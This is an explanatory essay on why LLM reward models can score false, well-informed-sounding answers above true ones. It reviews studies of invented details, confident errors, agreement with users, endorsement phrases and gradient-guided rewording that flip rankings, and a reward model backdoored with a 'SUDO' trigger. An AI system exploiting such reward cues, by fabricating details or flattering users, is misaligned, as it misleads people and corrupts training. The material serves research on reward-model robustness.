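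A reward model that sometimes misjudges which answer is true may give a keyword more weight than its own belief about the truth. If the model identifies the true answer 70% of the time, its belief will match the experts' choice in 70% of pairs that differ only in truth. The best weight for that belief is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. If the same experts choose the answer with the treaty's name 80% of the time when both answers are true, the best weight for the name is still ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The model's belief would have to be right more than 80% of the time to outweigh the name.

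The reanalysis by Hou and colleagues included scorers in roughly this position. They gave the SciArena answers to four language models, including the generative reward model Skywork-Critic-70B. The models could not open the cited papers, although the human voters could. More varied citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points per standard deviation with the models, compared with 1.8 points with the human voters. Skywork also penalized a higher number of citations by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for the human voters.

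Scorers that could not check the sources relied more on how the citations looked. But their prompt included an instruction to consider "appropriate use of citations", which may explain part of the effect.

### The case for rewarding cues

A scorer that can't check a claim can still use indirect evidence, such as whether the answer names the right treaty. People who know the subject are more likely to know the treaty's name. Suppose half the answers to some set of questions are true, and 60% of the true answers name the right treaty but only 20% of the false ones do. Then 75% of the answers that name it are true, compared with 33% of those that don't, so a scorer that ignored the name would make more mistakes.

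The name itself is also useful because the reader can look it up. Experts seem to value this kind of precision. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving o3, the top-ranked model on SciArena, and listed its precise technical terminology among its strengths.

The same defense applies to some of the apparent artifacts in the memorization study. The reward models' ranking of the 21 chatbots closely matched the users' ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. If one chatbot usually gives better answers, recognizing its style is a sensible way to guess the quality of its next answer. Verhoeven and colleagues correctly object that such a guess provides little information about human preferences outside the dataset, but it does work within the dataset.

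This defense is weaker for the question about 2048, because people who repeat the myth often name the Madrid Protocol correctly. If false answers name it as often as true ones do, the name is no evidence that an answer is true. The defense also doesn't cover a reward model that has already learned the answer. If the model gave C a 99% chance of being false before taking the name into account, the same 60% and 20% would lower that only to about 97%, which wouldn't justify scoring C above B.

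The defense also assumes that nobody chooses answers for their effect on the score. Suppose a policy learns that the name earns points and starts adding it to every answer, true or false. The share of true answers among those with the name then falls from 75% to 50%, the same as the share among all answers, so the name is no longer evidence that an answer is true. The reward model would still add 1.39 points each time, because it was trained on answers written before anyone had a reason to insert the name.

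## Do real reward models prefer false answers that sound well informed?

Sometimes they do. Researchers have raised the scores from open reward models by adding invented details, a quotation from a made-up person, or a sentence vouching for a wrong answer. The effects vary a lot with the question, and in some tests true answers usually score higher even when these additions favor the false one.

### Invented details about events that never happened

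Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for features that raise a reward model's score but make answers worse. They mainly studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Its developers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, so differences between its scores can be converted to preference probabilities.

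The researchers used a language model to look for biases rather than starting from a list of suspected ones. The model read sets of answers alongside their scores and proposed features that seemed more common in the high-scoring answers. The researchers measured the effect of each proposed feature, kept the most promising, asked for variations on those, and repeated the process on 20 topics.

To measure an effect, they made counterfactual pairs. They took an answer and had a second language model add the feature with as few changes as possible. Its instructions were to keep the length, style and tone, and to leave any mistakes in the original alone. Because a rewriter may bring in habits of its own, they used three from different companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They then computed

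bias strength = average of r(answer with the feature) − r(answer without it)

In the toy reward, this value is the 1.39 points for the treaty's name. Some features do improve answers, so a positive value doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore also had an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the same pairs. They counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favored it and the judge chose the version with it less than half the time.

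One topic was questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened. For example, a user asked whether a newspaper called the Continental Times had corrected a poll only in its online edition. The original answer said the assistant couldn't provide information about specific newspaper articles. The rewritten answer added that the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said, "That's false."

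Four of the features they tested resemble the cues in the Antarctica example. The three figures in each cell come from the three rewriters, in the order given above:

| Feature added | Topic | Change in score | How often the judge preferred it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a named official or agency, with no citation | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes, for both |
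| Claim to have run a search | Made-up events | +2.68, +0.19, +0.67 | 56%, 46%, 34% | No, for either |
| Short explanations of technical terms in parentheses | The AI's own consciousness | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% | Yes, for both |
| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | The AI's own consciousness | +2.22, +0.42, +0.24 | 21%, 29%, 23% | Only for the judge |

The unsupported quotation raised the score by a similar amount whichever model inserted it, and that amount is close to the toy weight of 1.39. The match is a coincidence, because the toy weight came from an assumed preference rate of 80%, but it suggests that the assumption was plausible.

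The psychology vocabulary is the closest thing in the study to a pure keyword, and its effect was inconsistent. It added more than 2 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but less than half a point with either of the other two rewriters. Something else in GPT-5 mini's edits may have caused most of the increase. If the researchers had used only GPT-5 mini, they could easily have reported a strong preference for technical terms.

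The quotation result made Wang and colleagues suspect a broader bias, so they wrote one more feature by hand, specific made-up details about the fictitious event that were "not overtly wrong". Adding such details raised the reward score by 2.52 points, plus or minus 0.51. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap predicts a 93% chance that a rater would choose the version with the invented details. The judge preferred those versions only 15.6% of the time.

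This is good evidence that a leading reward model can reward fabrication, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to the falsehood or the detail, because the edit adds both at once. The events never happened, so nobody can write a version with true details, and the test has no equivalent of answer A. A reward model that simply gives specific answers higher scores would produce the same result.

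The effects also varied a lot from answer to answer. Each rewriter edited about 240 answers per feature, so the margins of error on the quotation results imply a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, the fake quotation lowered the score in more than a third of the pairs.

### Confident errors and hedged truths

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did compare true answers with false ones. They varied both whether an answer was true and how confident it sounded, much as the four Antarctica answers vary in whether they are true and whether they name the treaty. They took questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and gave each answer in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

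A reward model that can answer the question should rank the direct right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 family, including the one Wang and colleagues studied, one from AllenAI, and an older, weaker one built on the language model DeBERTa. All five significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

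A reward model that doesn't know the answer has some reason to favor confident answers, since people who say they are unsure are probably wrong more often. That reason doesn't apply when the model can tell which answer is right, and these models showed some ability to do so. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to right answers and recorded which version each model scored highest. They then checked whether a model preferred higher confidence on the questions it got right. The rank correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest of the five models, and about zero for the DeBERTa model.

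Another of their tests shows more clearly that a reward model can score a false answer above a correct one it had previously ranked first. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which it had given the correct option its highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models scored it above the correct option on 24% to 63% of these questions. The figure was 31% for the leading Skywork model and 58% for the AllenAI model.

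Some of the original correct choices may have been luck. The DeBERTa model had picked the correct option on every one of these questions, but when the user suggested that option, it preferred agreement only 60% of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the AllenAI model's 58%, though, because that model preferred agreement with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time. It seems to have given more weight to agreement with the user than to what it had encoded about the answer.

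People who ask about the Antarctic mining ban often believe that it ends in 2048, and some will say so in the question. A false answer could then gain points for agreeing with the user as well as for naming the Madrid Protocol.

### Phrases that vouch for an answer

Reward models can also respond to cues much cruder than a treaty's name. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model ranking two answers to the question of when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The right answer was "The Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776." The wrong one was "July 4, 1776", the date on which Congress adopted the text. The model first ranked them correctly, but it reversed the ranking after the researchers added a warning to the right answer that it "may be harmful or misleading" and added "This response is helpful and safe for general users"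 to the wrong one.

They repeated this on about 1,080 pairs built from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and on 2,312 pairs about harmful requests, taken from Anthropic's preference collection. For each pair that a reward model initially ranked correctly, they tried up to five combinations of a warning and an endorsement, stopping when one reversed the ranking.

In a separate attack, they used the reward model's own gradients to find the words that most affected each score. GPT-4o then replaced those words with others of similar meaning, for up to 15 rounds. The results on TruthfulQA were:

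| Reward model | Ranked the truthful answer first, before any change | Of those, reversed by added phrases | Of those, reversed by targeted rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4% | 85.0% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 14.4% | 99.4% | 60.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 63.6% | 23.9% | 27.7% |

Beaver-7B is a safety-trained model. Researchers studying sabotage corrupted 10% of the last model's training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse the model's rankings. On the pairs about harmful requests, the added phrases reversed 36.0% of the leading Skywork model's correct rankings and 76.0% of Beaver's.

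These rates overstate what one phrase would do, because the researchers changed both answers in opposite directions and counted a single success in five attempts as a reversal. They also say the changes preserve the meaning, which is debatable. A warning that an answer may be misleading is a claim about that answer, and a reader who couldn't check the date might reasonably take it seriously. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people's preferences would stay the same.

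In the Declaration pair, the right answer is a full sentence and the wrong one is only a date, so the reward model may have ranked them correctly at first because of their form.

The most surprising figures are in the table's first column, although the study focuses on the reversals. Before anyone altered the answers, the two Skywork models scored the answer marked as false above the truthful one in about 72% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

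Part of this may come from how the researchers built the pairs. The truthful answers were TruthfulQA's reference answers. The false ones came from two Llama language models and scored below 0.5 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference. A correct answer in unusual words could score below 0.5 and be labeled false.

The two kinds of answer also had different authors, so reward models may simply give higher scores to the way chatbots write. Or they may have learned the misconceptions that TruthfulQA was designed to test. Only this last explanation would mean that the models had learned false information, and the published accuracies can't separate the three explanations. The sabotaged model did best on these pairs but scored less than half as high as the leading Skywork model on RewardBench 2, so it is hard to read the column as a measure of each model's factual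 knowledge.

### Correcting the score from inside the model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested two ways to undo the reversals without retraining the reward model. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a hidden state into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compared the features of altered and unaltered answers to find which ones the alterations activated.

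The first method, feature steering, suppresses the 200 features that the alterations increased most. The second, residual correction, leaves the reward model alone and adds a learned adjustment to its score:

corrected score = r + c

Here c is a weighted sum of the answer's features. The researchers trained the weights on altered pairs to restore the original ranking, and they penalized changes to the scores of unaltered answers.

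Residual correction was far better than steering at countering the added phrases. For the leading Skywork model on TruthfulQA, it restored the correct ranking in 92.3% of the reversed pairs held out for testing, while steering restored 17.9%. If those pairs were typical, the correction would cut the share of correct rankings that the phrases could reverse from 85% to about 7%. It changed only 1.3% of the rankings that were already correct.

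Rewording was harder to undo. Residual correction restored 51.7% of those pairs on TruthfulQA and only 20.5% on the pairs about harmful requests. The researchers think rewording affects features that also carry legitimate meaning. Steering lowered the smaller Skywork model's overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to below 61% in every configuration.

To test whether the correction had only learned to recognize the ten phrases it was trained on, the researchers applied it to the pairs about harmful requests with new phrases in the style of editorial notes, such as "Verified as accurate" and "Flagged for factual errors". It restored 68.7% of the reversed pairs, compared with 81.3% for the training phrases, so it had learned something more general about sentences that praise or condemn an answer.

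This procedure does not teach the reward model any facts. The researchers trained and tested the corrections only on pairs that the model had ranked correctly before the phrases were added. They did not report how the corrections affected the other 72% of the TruthfulQA pairs, where the model already gave the answer marked as false a higher score.

### How much wording matters without an attacker

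Those tests searched for changes that would break each ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) instead applied fixed changes to every item and counted how many rankings broke. It took the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and altered its prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some of the changes imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors. Others are deliberately distracting, such as repeating "and true is true" five times at the end of a text.

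All ten leading reward models tested, including three generative ones, lost accuracy when the benchmark's text was changed, and the harsher changes often made them less accurate than chance. Of the seven models that output a score, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer choosing a reward model by benchmark rank might therefore have chosen differently after a change in punctuation or spelling.

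One of the changes involves a real cue that accompanies correct answers. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its result in a box, using the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, while the incorrect solution always puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

After the swap, the true answer in each pair lacks the familiar cue and the false one has it, as with B and C. The true answer still won 73% of the time, whereas the toy formula predicts that B would beat C only 27% of the time. Correctness therefore usually outweighed format in these mathematics problems, but the original accuracy exaggerated how well the models could recognize a correct solution.

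Ordinary paraphrasing did less harm than most of the other changes. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model of their own in the standard way and measured how many percentage points of accuracy it lost:

| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | Lost after paraphrasing | Lost after the other changes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
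| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

When a language model rephrased both answers, most of the rankings stayed the same, which counts against the view that reward models respond to little except surface wording. The 63% reversal rate for targeted rewording came from a search for the most sensitive words, so it reflects the worst case.

But a reward model could pass a paraphrase test and still overvalue a treaty's name. A paraphrase of "Under the Madrid Protocol, the ban expires in 2048" would normally keep the words "Madrid Protocol", because the treaty has no other common name. Paraphrasing changes ordinary words and tends to leave names, dates and technical terms in place, so a paraphrase test may miss the cues that make a false answer sound well informed.

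Wu and colleagues also tried to make their reward model less sensitive to wording. They paraphrased each training answer and added a penalty when the two versions received different scores:

loss = (r(answer) − target)² + 10 × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

This model learned to predict human quality ratings instead of learning from comparisons. On the chat questions, the average loss of accuracy across all changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, even though paraphrases were the only altered texts in training. But accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Some of the original accuracy may have depended on wording details that the penalty taught the model to ignore.

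### Deleting the question

Whether an answer is true depends on the question, so a reward model that checks truth should need to see both. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics by deleting the problem and scoring the solution alone.

They sampled solutions from a 7-billion-parameter language model specialized in mathematics and used a small Skywork reward model to pick the best of several, a procedure called best-of-n, where n is the number of samples. Without a reward model, the language model solved an average of 64.4% of the problems in four test sets. With the reward model choosing among 16 solutions, it solved 66.5%. When the reward model was given the solutions without the problem, it solved 66.1%, which is about four-fifths of the improvement.

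Deleting the question also changed the scores themselves less than any other alteration. Of the deletions, removing all the working and leaving only the final result changed them most. The reward model did use the question when it had one, though. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores much more than deleting the question did, and pairing a solution with a different question had an effect in between.

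Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent with itself and with the question, if there is one. The results fit that conclusion, but it is less damaging than it may sound. A worked solution usually restates the quantities in the problem, so a careful human grader could also spot many errors without seeing the question. Deleting the question also couldn't do much harm, because the reward model had added only 2.1 points before the deletion.

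These reward models also differ from those in the other tests because their developers trained them on labels for correct and incorrect solutions, not on human preferences. Even so, they seem to have learned to check for coherence. This works in mathematics, where a mistake usually makes one line contradict another. But the claim in Answer C about Antarctica, "The ban expires in 2048 unless countries renew it", is coherent, and a reader can find the error only by knowing what the Protocol provides.

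### What a factuality score covers

Developers who want to know how well a reward model judges factual accuracy will probably look at the Factuality part of RewardBench 2. Each question has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, so guessing would score 25%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports a score of 80.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 76.6% for the smaller model in the same series, built on Qwen3-4B. Beaver-7B scored 24.6%, no better than guessing.

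Fein and colleagues also report that the larger Skywork model ranks first on the whole benchmark, so its 80.8% on factuality gives a fair idea of what a top-ranked open model achieves, although a model with a lower overall rank could do better on factuality. The larger Skywork model scored higher on judging whether an answer stays on topic (98.0%) and on safety (95.1%).

The same model ranked the truthful answer first in only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, although it scored well above chance on the other test of truth. The toy reward shows the same split between pairs like A and C and pairs like B and C.

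The way the two tests were built makes this explanation plausible for the real model too. In the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, language models wrote both the true and the false answers, so a preference for the way chatbots write would not consistently favor either kind. In the TruthfulQA pairs, language models wrote only the false answers, so the same preference could favor those. Style is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because both tests contain mislabeled pairs and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong.

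A developer could test whether style explains the low accuracy by having one language model rewrite both answers in each TruthfulQA pair in the same style, then scoring them again with the reward model. If accuracy rose well above 50%, the reward model would have encoded the facts but given more weight to style. If accuracy stayed near 28%, the reward model would have learned the misconceptions, or the labels would be wrong.

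### Which models and which questions

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favored direct answers and were influenced by a user's suggestion. In the instability study, added phrases reversed some rankings in all four models. The evidence on invented details is much narrower, because Wang and colleagues tested only the Skywork V2 family to save money. All of these studies included Skywork models, and every model tested was open. The private reward models that large AI companies use for their own chatbots could be better or worse.

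*RewardExplainer* (2026) studied a different model, RM-Mistral-7B. The researchers generated explanations for its scores on 50 pairs of answers, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and grouped them into six likely weaknesses. Two of these were preferences for polished or prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. The sample is small, and a preference for prestigious language doesn't by itself mean that a false answer would score higher than a true one.

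Two reward models may respond to the same cue in opposite ways. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The older DeBERTa model preferred correct solutions to wrong ones more often when the correct solutions were long. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a shorter wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the well-known preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Padding a false answer with detail might therefore raise its score under one reward model and lower it under another.

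A cue's effect on one kind of question is also a poor guide to its effect on another. Wang and colleagues found that putting three spaces between words raised the leading Skywork model's scores by 2.37 points when the user wanted support for a conspiracy theory, but lowered them by 2.34 points when the user wanted a scientific concept explained and by 3.68 points when the user wanted a work email. The 2.52-point gain for invented details may therefore not apply to other questions, because it was measured on events that the reward model could have no information about.

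Unlike the made-up events, the Antarctic mining ban is real and well documented. The closest of the 20 topics involved users who firmly believe a subtle misconception and ask for the chatbot's opinion. The search found no confirmed bias on that topic, or on medical advice or scientific explanations. It could easily have missed one, because it can only start from features that already appear in some of the sampled answers, and Wang and colleagues do not think they found every bias. Still, because it found none on the closest topic, we should not assume that the result for made-up events applies to the question about 2048.

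## What happens inside the model when a phrase raises the score?

The tests so far changed an answer's text and recorded how the score changed. With an open reward model, researchers can also examine the hidden states that the model computes from the text before it outputs a score. These states could show whether a treaty's name raises the score by itself, and whether the model also encodes the facts that the name can outweigh.

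### From a phrase to a number

The output layer computes the score as r = w·h + b. We can treat the weights w and the hidden state h as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. Changing h in the direction of w raises the score, changing it in the opposite direction lowers it, and changing it at right angles to w has no effect.

Researchers often describe a hidden state as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction, d, and an activation, f, which is larger when the feature is more strongly present in the text. Putting that sum into the formula for the score gives

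r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + constant

Suppose a reward model has a feature for official documents with w·d = 0.695, and the words "Madrid Protocol" give it an activation of 2. The phrase then adds 2 × 0.695 = 1.39 points, the same as its weight in the toy reward. It adds this amount to both the true answer A and the false answer C, because this term doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. Any penalty for C's error has to come from another feature.

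The treaty's name comes near the start of answer C, but the output layer reads only the last token. Information about the name must therefore reach that token through attention, a mechanism that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Nadaf tested this account on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 with six concepts. The test estimated a direction for each concept from contrasting examples, added different amounts of that direction to the model's hidden states, and measured the change in the score:

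| Concept | Alignment with w (cosine) | Points gained per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. For all six concepts, the gain is about 2.9 times the alignment, as the formula predicts if the added direction reaches the output layer almost unchanged.

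This confirms the arithmetic but is weaker evidence about how the model scores real answers. Adding either the confidence direction or the hedging direction raised the score, even though the two concepts are nearly opposite, so the estimated directions probably have something else in common. Agreement had the highest alignment of the six concepts, but when Nadaf scored two pairs of actual texts, the model gave the flattering versions lower scores. Two pairs are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to predict a reward model's behavior from a concept's direction alone.

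### Sparse autoencoders

To find features without choosing the concepts in advance, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the corrections described earlier. It learns its list of features by trying to rebuild the hidden state from them, and its training loss has two parts:

loss = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first part penalizes errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalizes activations, so the network learns to describe each text with only a few features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and guess what the feature represents.

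The 2024 study *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Riggs used sparse autoencoders for six of the model's layers, with about 32,000 features each. For the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps, he estimated how much each feature affected the score. He then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and reran the model to measure their actual effects.

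One feature was active on the word "know" after "I don't". Removing this feature raised the score of one human-preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, that reply scored −7.19, lower than the unrelated sentence "Paris is the capital of France." The reply's missing punctuation explained part of that gap. The counts of web addresses and "I don't know" in the training pairs suggest that the model could have learned such penalties from them.

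Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer "France's capital is Paris" also raised the score considerably, though the phrase adds no information about France. Riggs found four features behind the increase, including one for "No problem" that was active only after a "Thank you". Removing all four features lowered the score a lot, but not to its original level. When the answer was worded "The capital of France is Paris", removing them canceled the increase in two of the altered versions.

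Admitting a mistake and telling the user "You're right" also raised scores on questions about Paris, Mark Twain, whales and the solar system. Here too, removing the relevant features closed only part of the gap.

The remainder may have several causes. Sparse autoencoders rebuild hidden states imperfectly, and Riggs found that those for later layers worked badly. A concept can also be spread across many features. When he studied repeated text, for example, removing one feature left a clear penalty, and removing a second, for punctuation after repeated text, eliminated most of that penalty.

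The features most like one for a treaty's name were active on the names of films and famous people. They seemed to affect the reward, but Riggs could not use them to change an answer's score. He later suspected that they responded to items in a list. A researcher who had only read the texts in which they were active might have concluded that famous names raised the score.

### A weak model and unusual phrases

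One commenter on the study found the features so superficial that he wondered whether the method could detect only simple patterns or the reward model really was that crude. Riggs considered this reward model weak and said he would be very surprised if ChatGPT's had the same problems.

Another commenter pointed out that the test phrases were unlike anything in the training data. Riggs agreed that this probably explained the "Thank you" result. As far as he knew, the chatbot in the training conversations never thanked itself and then replied, so the reward model hadn't been trained to score such text sensibly.

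Later work answers the first objection better than the second. The warnings and endorsements tested in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reversed 85% of a leading model's correct rankings on TruthfulQA, so strong reward models can also respond to irrelevant phrases. But few chatbots vouch for their own answers this way, so that text is unusual too. Neither study tested ordinary names like the one in "Under the Madrid Protocol", which is a normal way to begin an answer about Antarctica.

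The newer study also found that the added phrases activated many features that are rarely active in normal answers. On the pairs about harmful requests, a classifier could tell altered pairs from unaltered ones with 93.9% accuracy when given the sparse autoencoder's features, and 68.9% when given the hidden states directly.

But detecting a phrase is easier than explaining its effect on the score. Suppressing the features that increased most restored only 25.2% of the reversed rankings on those pairs. Like the 2024 study, this one found features that accompanied the phrases but explained only part of the phrases' effect.

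Other researchers have tried to link features to the score more directly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that a few features account for each score. *SteerRM* (2026) finds and suppresses formatting-related features in existing reward models.

### Contributions and causes

A developer could also ask which part of the network produced a score. Each layer of the models that Nadaf studied has two components. The first uses attention to move information between tokens, and the second, called an MLP, processes the information at each token. Every component adds its output to a running total that becomes the final hidden state. Apart from a final rescaling step, the score is therefore a sum with one term for each component:

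r = w·(initial state) + Σ w·(attention output) + Σ w·(MLP output) + b

Both models have 32 layers and so 64 components. In Skywork, the MLPs in the last three layers nearly always made the largest contributions. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers also formed late, reaching half its final size about 90% of the way through the network.

Nadaf then tested whether the components with the largest contributions also had the largest causal effects. The test ran the model on a chosen answer, replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for the rejected answer, and measured the change in the score. If contributions revealed causes, the two rankings of the 64 components would be similar, with a rank correlation close to 1. They were not:

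| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last layer's MLP made the largest contribution, at 5.60 points, but replacing its output barely changed the score. Replacing the first layer's MLP output changed the score by 30.31 points.

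A component's contribution to the score can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose an early component detects "Madrid Protocol" and records it in a direction at right angles to w. A later component uses that record to add 1.39 points. The early component's contribution is zero, but removing it would lower the answer's score by 1.39 points. If a second late component can make up for the loss of the first, removing the first late component might not lower the score at all, even though its contribution is 1.39.

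Nadaf attributes these results to redundancy in the network. Redundancy doesn't easily explain the last layer, though, because no later layer can make up for a change there. Perhaps the last MLP adds a similar amount to both answers' scores. Swapping its outputs would then change little, just as the treaty's name adds 1.39 points to both A and C without changing the gap between them.

The replacement test also has problems. The average gap between chosen and rejected helpfulness answers in Skywork was only 6.4 points, so a change of 30.31 is much larger than one would expect from giving the model some information about the rejected answer. Nadaf acknowledges that mixing the internal states of two texts may have produced a state that no real text would cause. The comparison also used only one pair for each quality, three per model, so the correlations could change a lot with more data.

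Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust a display that highlights "Madrid Protocol" as the source of a high score. The tests examined model components rather than words, but a phrase's contribution to the score can also differ from its causal effect. The highlighted phrase might add equally to both answers' scores, or removing it might leave the score unchanged.

The more direct test is to change the words and score the answer again, as with answers A and B. But an edit can change more than the researcher intended. Riggs gave the example of accidentally removing an answer's final punctuation while shortening it. He suggested that sparse autoencoders could show which other features an edit had changed, so the two methods work best together.

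### Scoring one word at a time

A simpler way to study keywords is to remove everything else from the answer. In 2025, Christian and colleagues scored every one-token reply to their question about the greatest thing ever, which let them rank a reward model's whole vocabulary without guessing which words mattered.

The two models that favored variants of "Love" and "Freedom" also differed in how they scored other tokens. The one built on Gemma gave a high score to "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. It gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, profanity and words for violence, while many of the lowest-scoring tokens for the model built on Llama were fragments of computer code.

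Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, slightly below "jihadists" at −11.06. The researchers think these words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the model penalized them for the sentences they had appeared in during training, even when the new answer contained no such sentence. A treaty's name could gain points in the same way if it usually appeared in good answers.

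A word's score still depended on the question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. A few replies, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best thing and the worst. The toy reward is too simple because it adds 1.39 points for the treaty's name whatever the question. A real model might give the name a large bonus on a legal question and none on a question about penguins.

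Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This could happen because positive words are more common in English, so they repeated the analysis while controlling for how positive or negative each word was:

| Question asked for | Models favoring common words | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
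| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The evidence for a general preference for common words is mixed, because the effect nearly disappeared for the best thing but not for the worst. Such a preference would not obviously raise the score of a treaty's name, which is much rarer than "current rules".

### Preferences from pretraining

The finding about common words made the researchers suspect that reward models keep some tendencies of the language models they are built from. In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues traced the "Love" and "Freedom" difference to those language models. They expanded the test to 54 versions of the question and used 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups, one about individual achievement and the other about relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher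 than those built on Gemma did, and ranked the relationship words lower.

The language models differed in the same way before anyone had turned them into reward models. To compare them, the researchers calculated a score for each possible reply:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the reply and q is the probability that Llama does. The score is positive if Llama is more likely to give it, and the first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. Among the more than 85,000 tokens in the main comparison, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

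In the researchers' own training runs, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially. Two existing reward models they examined, trained on more than 630,000 preferences, still differed strikingly. The developers of those two models had used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

The study did not test factual questions, but it suggests that two developers could train reward models on identical votes about Antarctica and get different score gaps between answers B and C. A reward model learns associations with the name "Madrid Protocol" during pretraining, and tens of thousands of preference pairs may not be enough to replace them.

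### Evidence that reward models encode facts

Pretraining also gives a reward model factual knowledge, which its score can reflect. The clearest demonstration comes from Nikulkov, who trained reward models differently so that their scores would be meaningful before the end of an answer. The ordinary models he tested were only 48% to 60% accurate halfway through an answer.

His method adds a penalty for each token in the answer:

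penalty = (score after this token − final score)²

Training treats the final score as fixed and penalizes earlier scores for differing from it. A second penalty discourages large jumps in score between neighboring tokens. Partway through an answer, the best estimate of the final score is its average over the ways the answer might continue, so each intermediate score becomes a forecast. Accuracy halfway through the answer rose to as much as 88.9%, while accuracy at the end barely changed.

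With such a model, a researcher can see where an answer gains or loses points. Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and scored a reply that had 10 where 8 belonged. The modified model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the later numbers were correct. An ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout, so the error did not stand out.

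In the earlier test on the capital of Italy, the score partly recovered after the true nickname, "The Eternal City", but not after the false one, "The City of Love". The two nicknames follow the same words and are equally fluent, so a preference for detail or confident wording can't explain the difference. The model must have encoded something about which nickname belongs to Rome.

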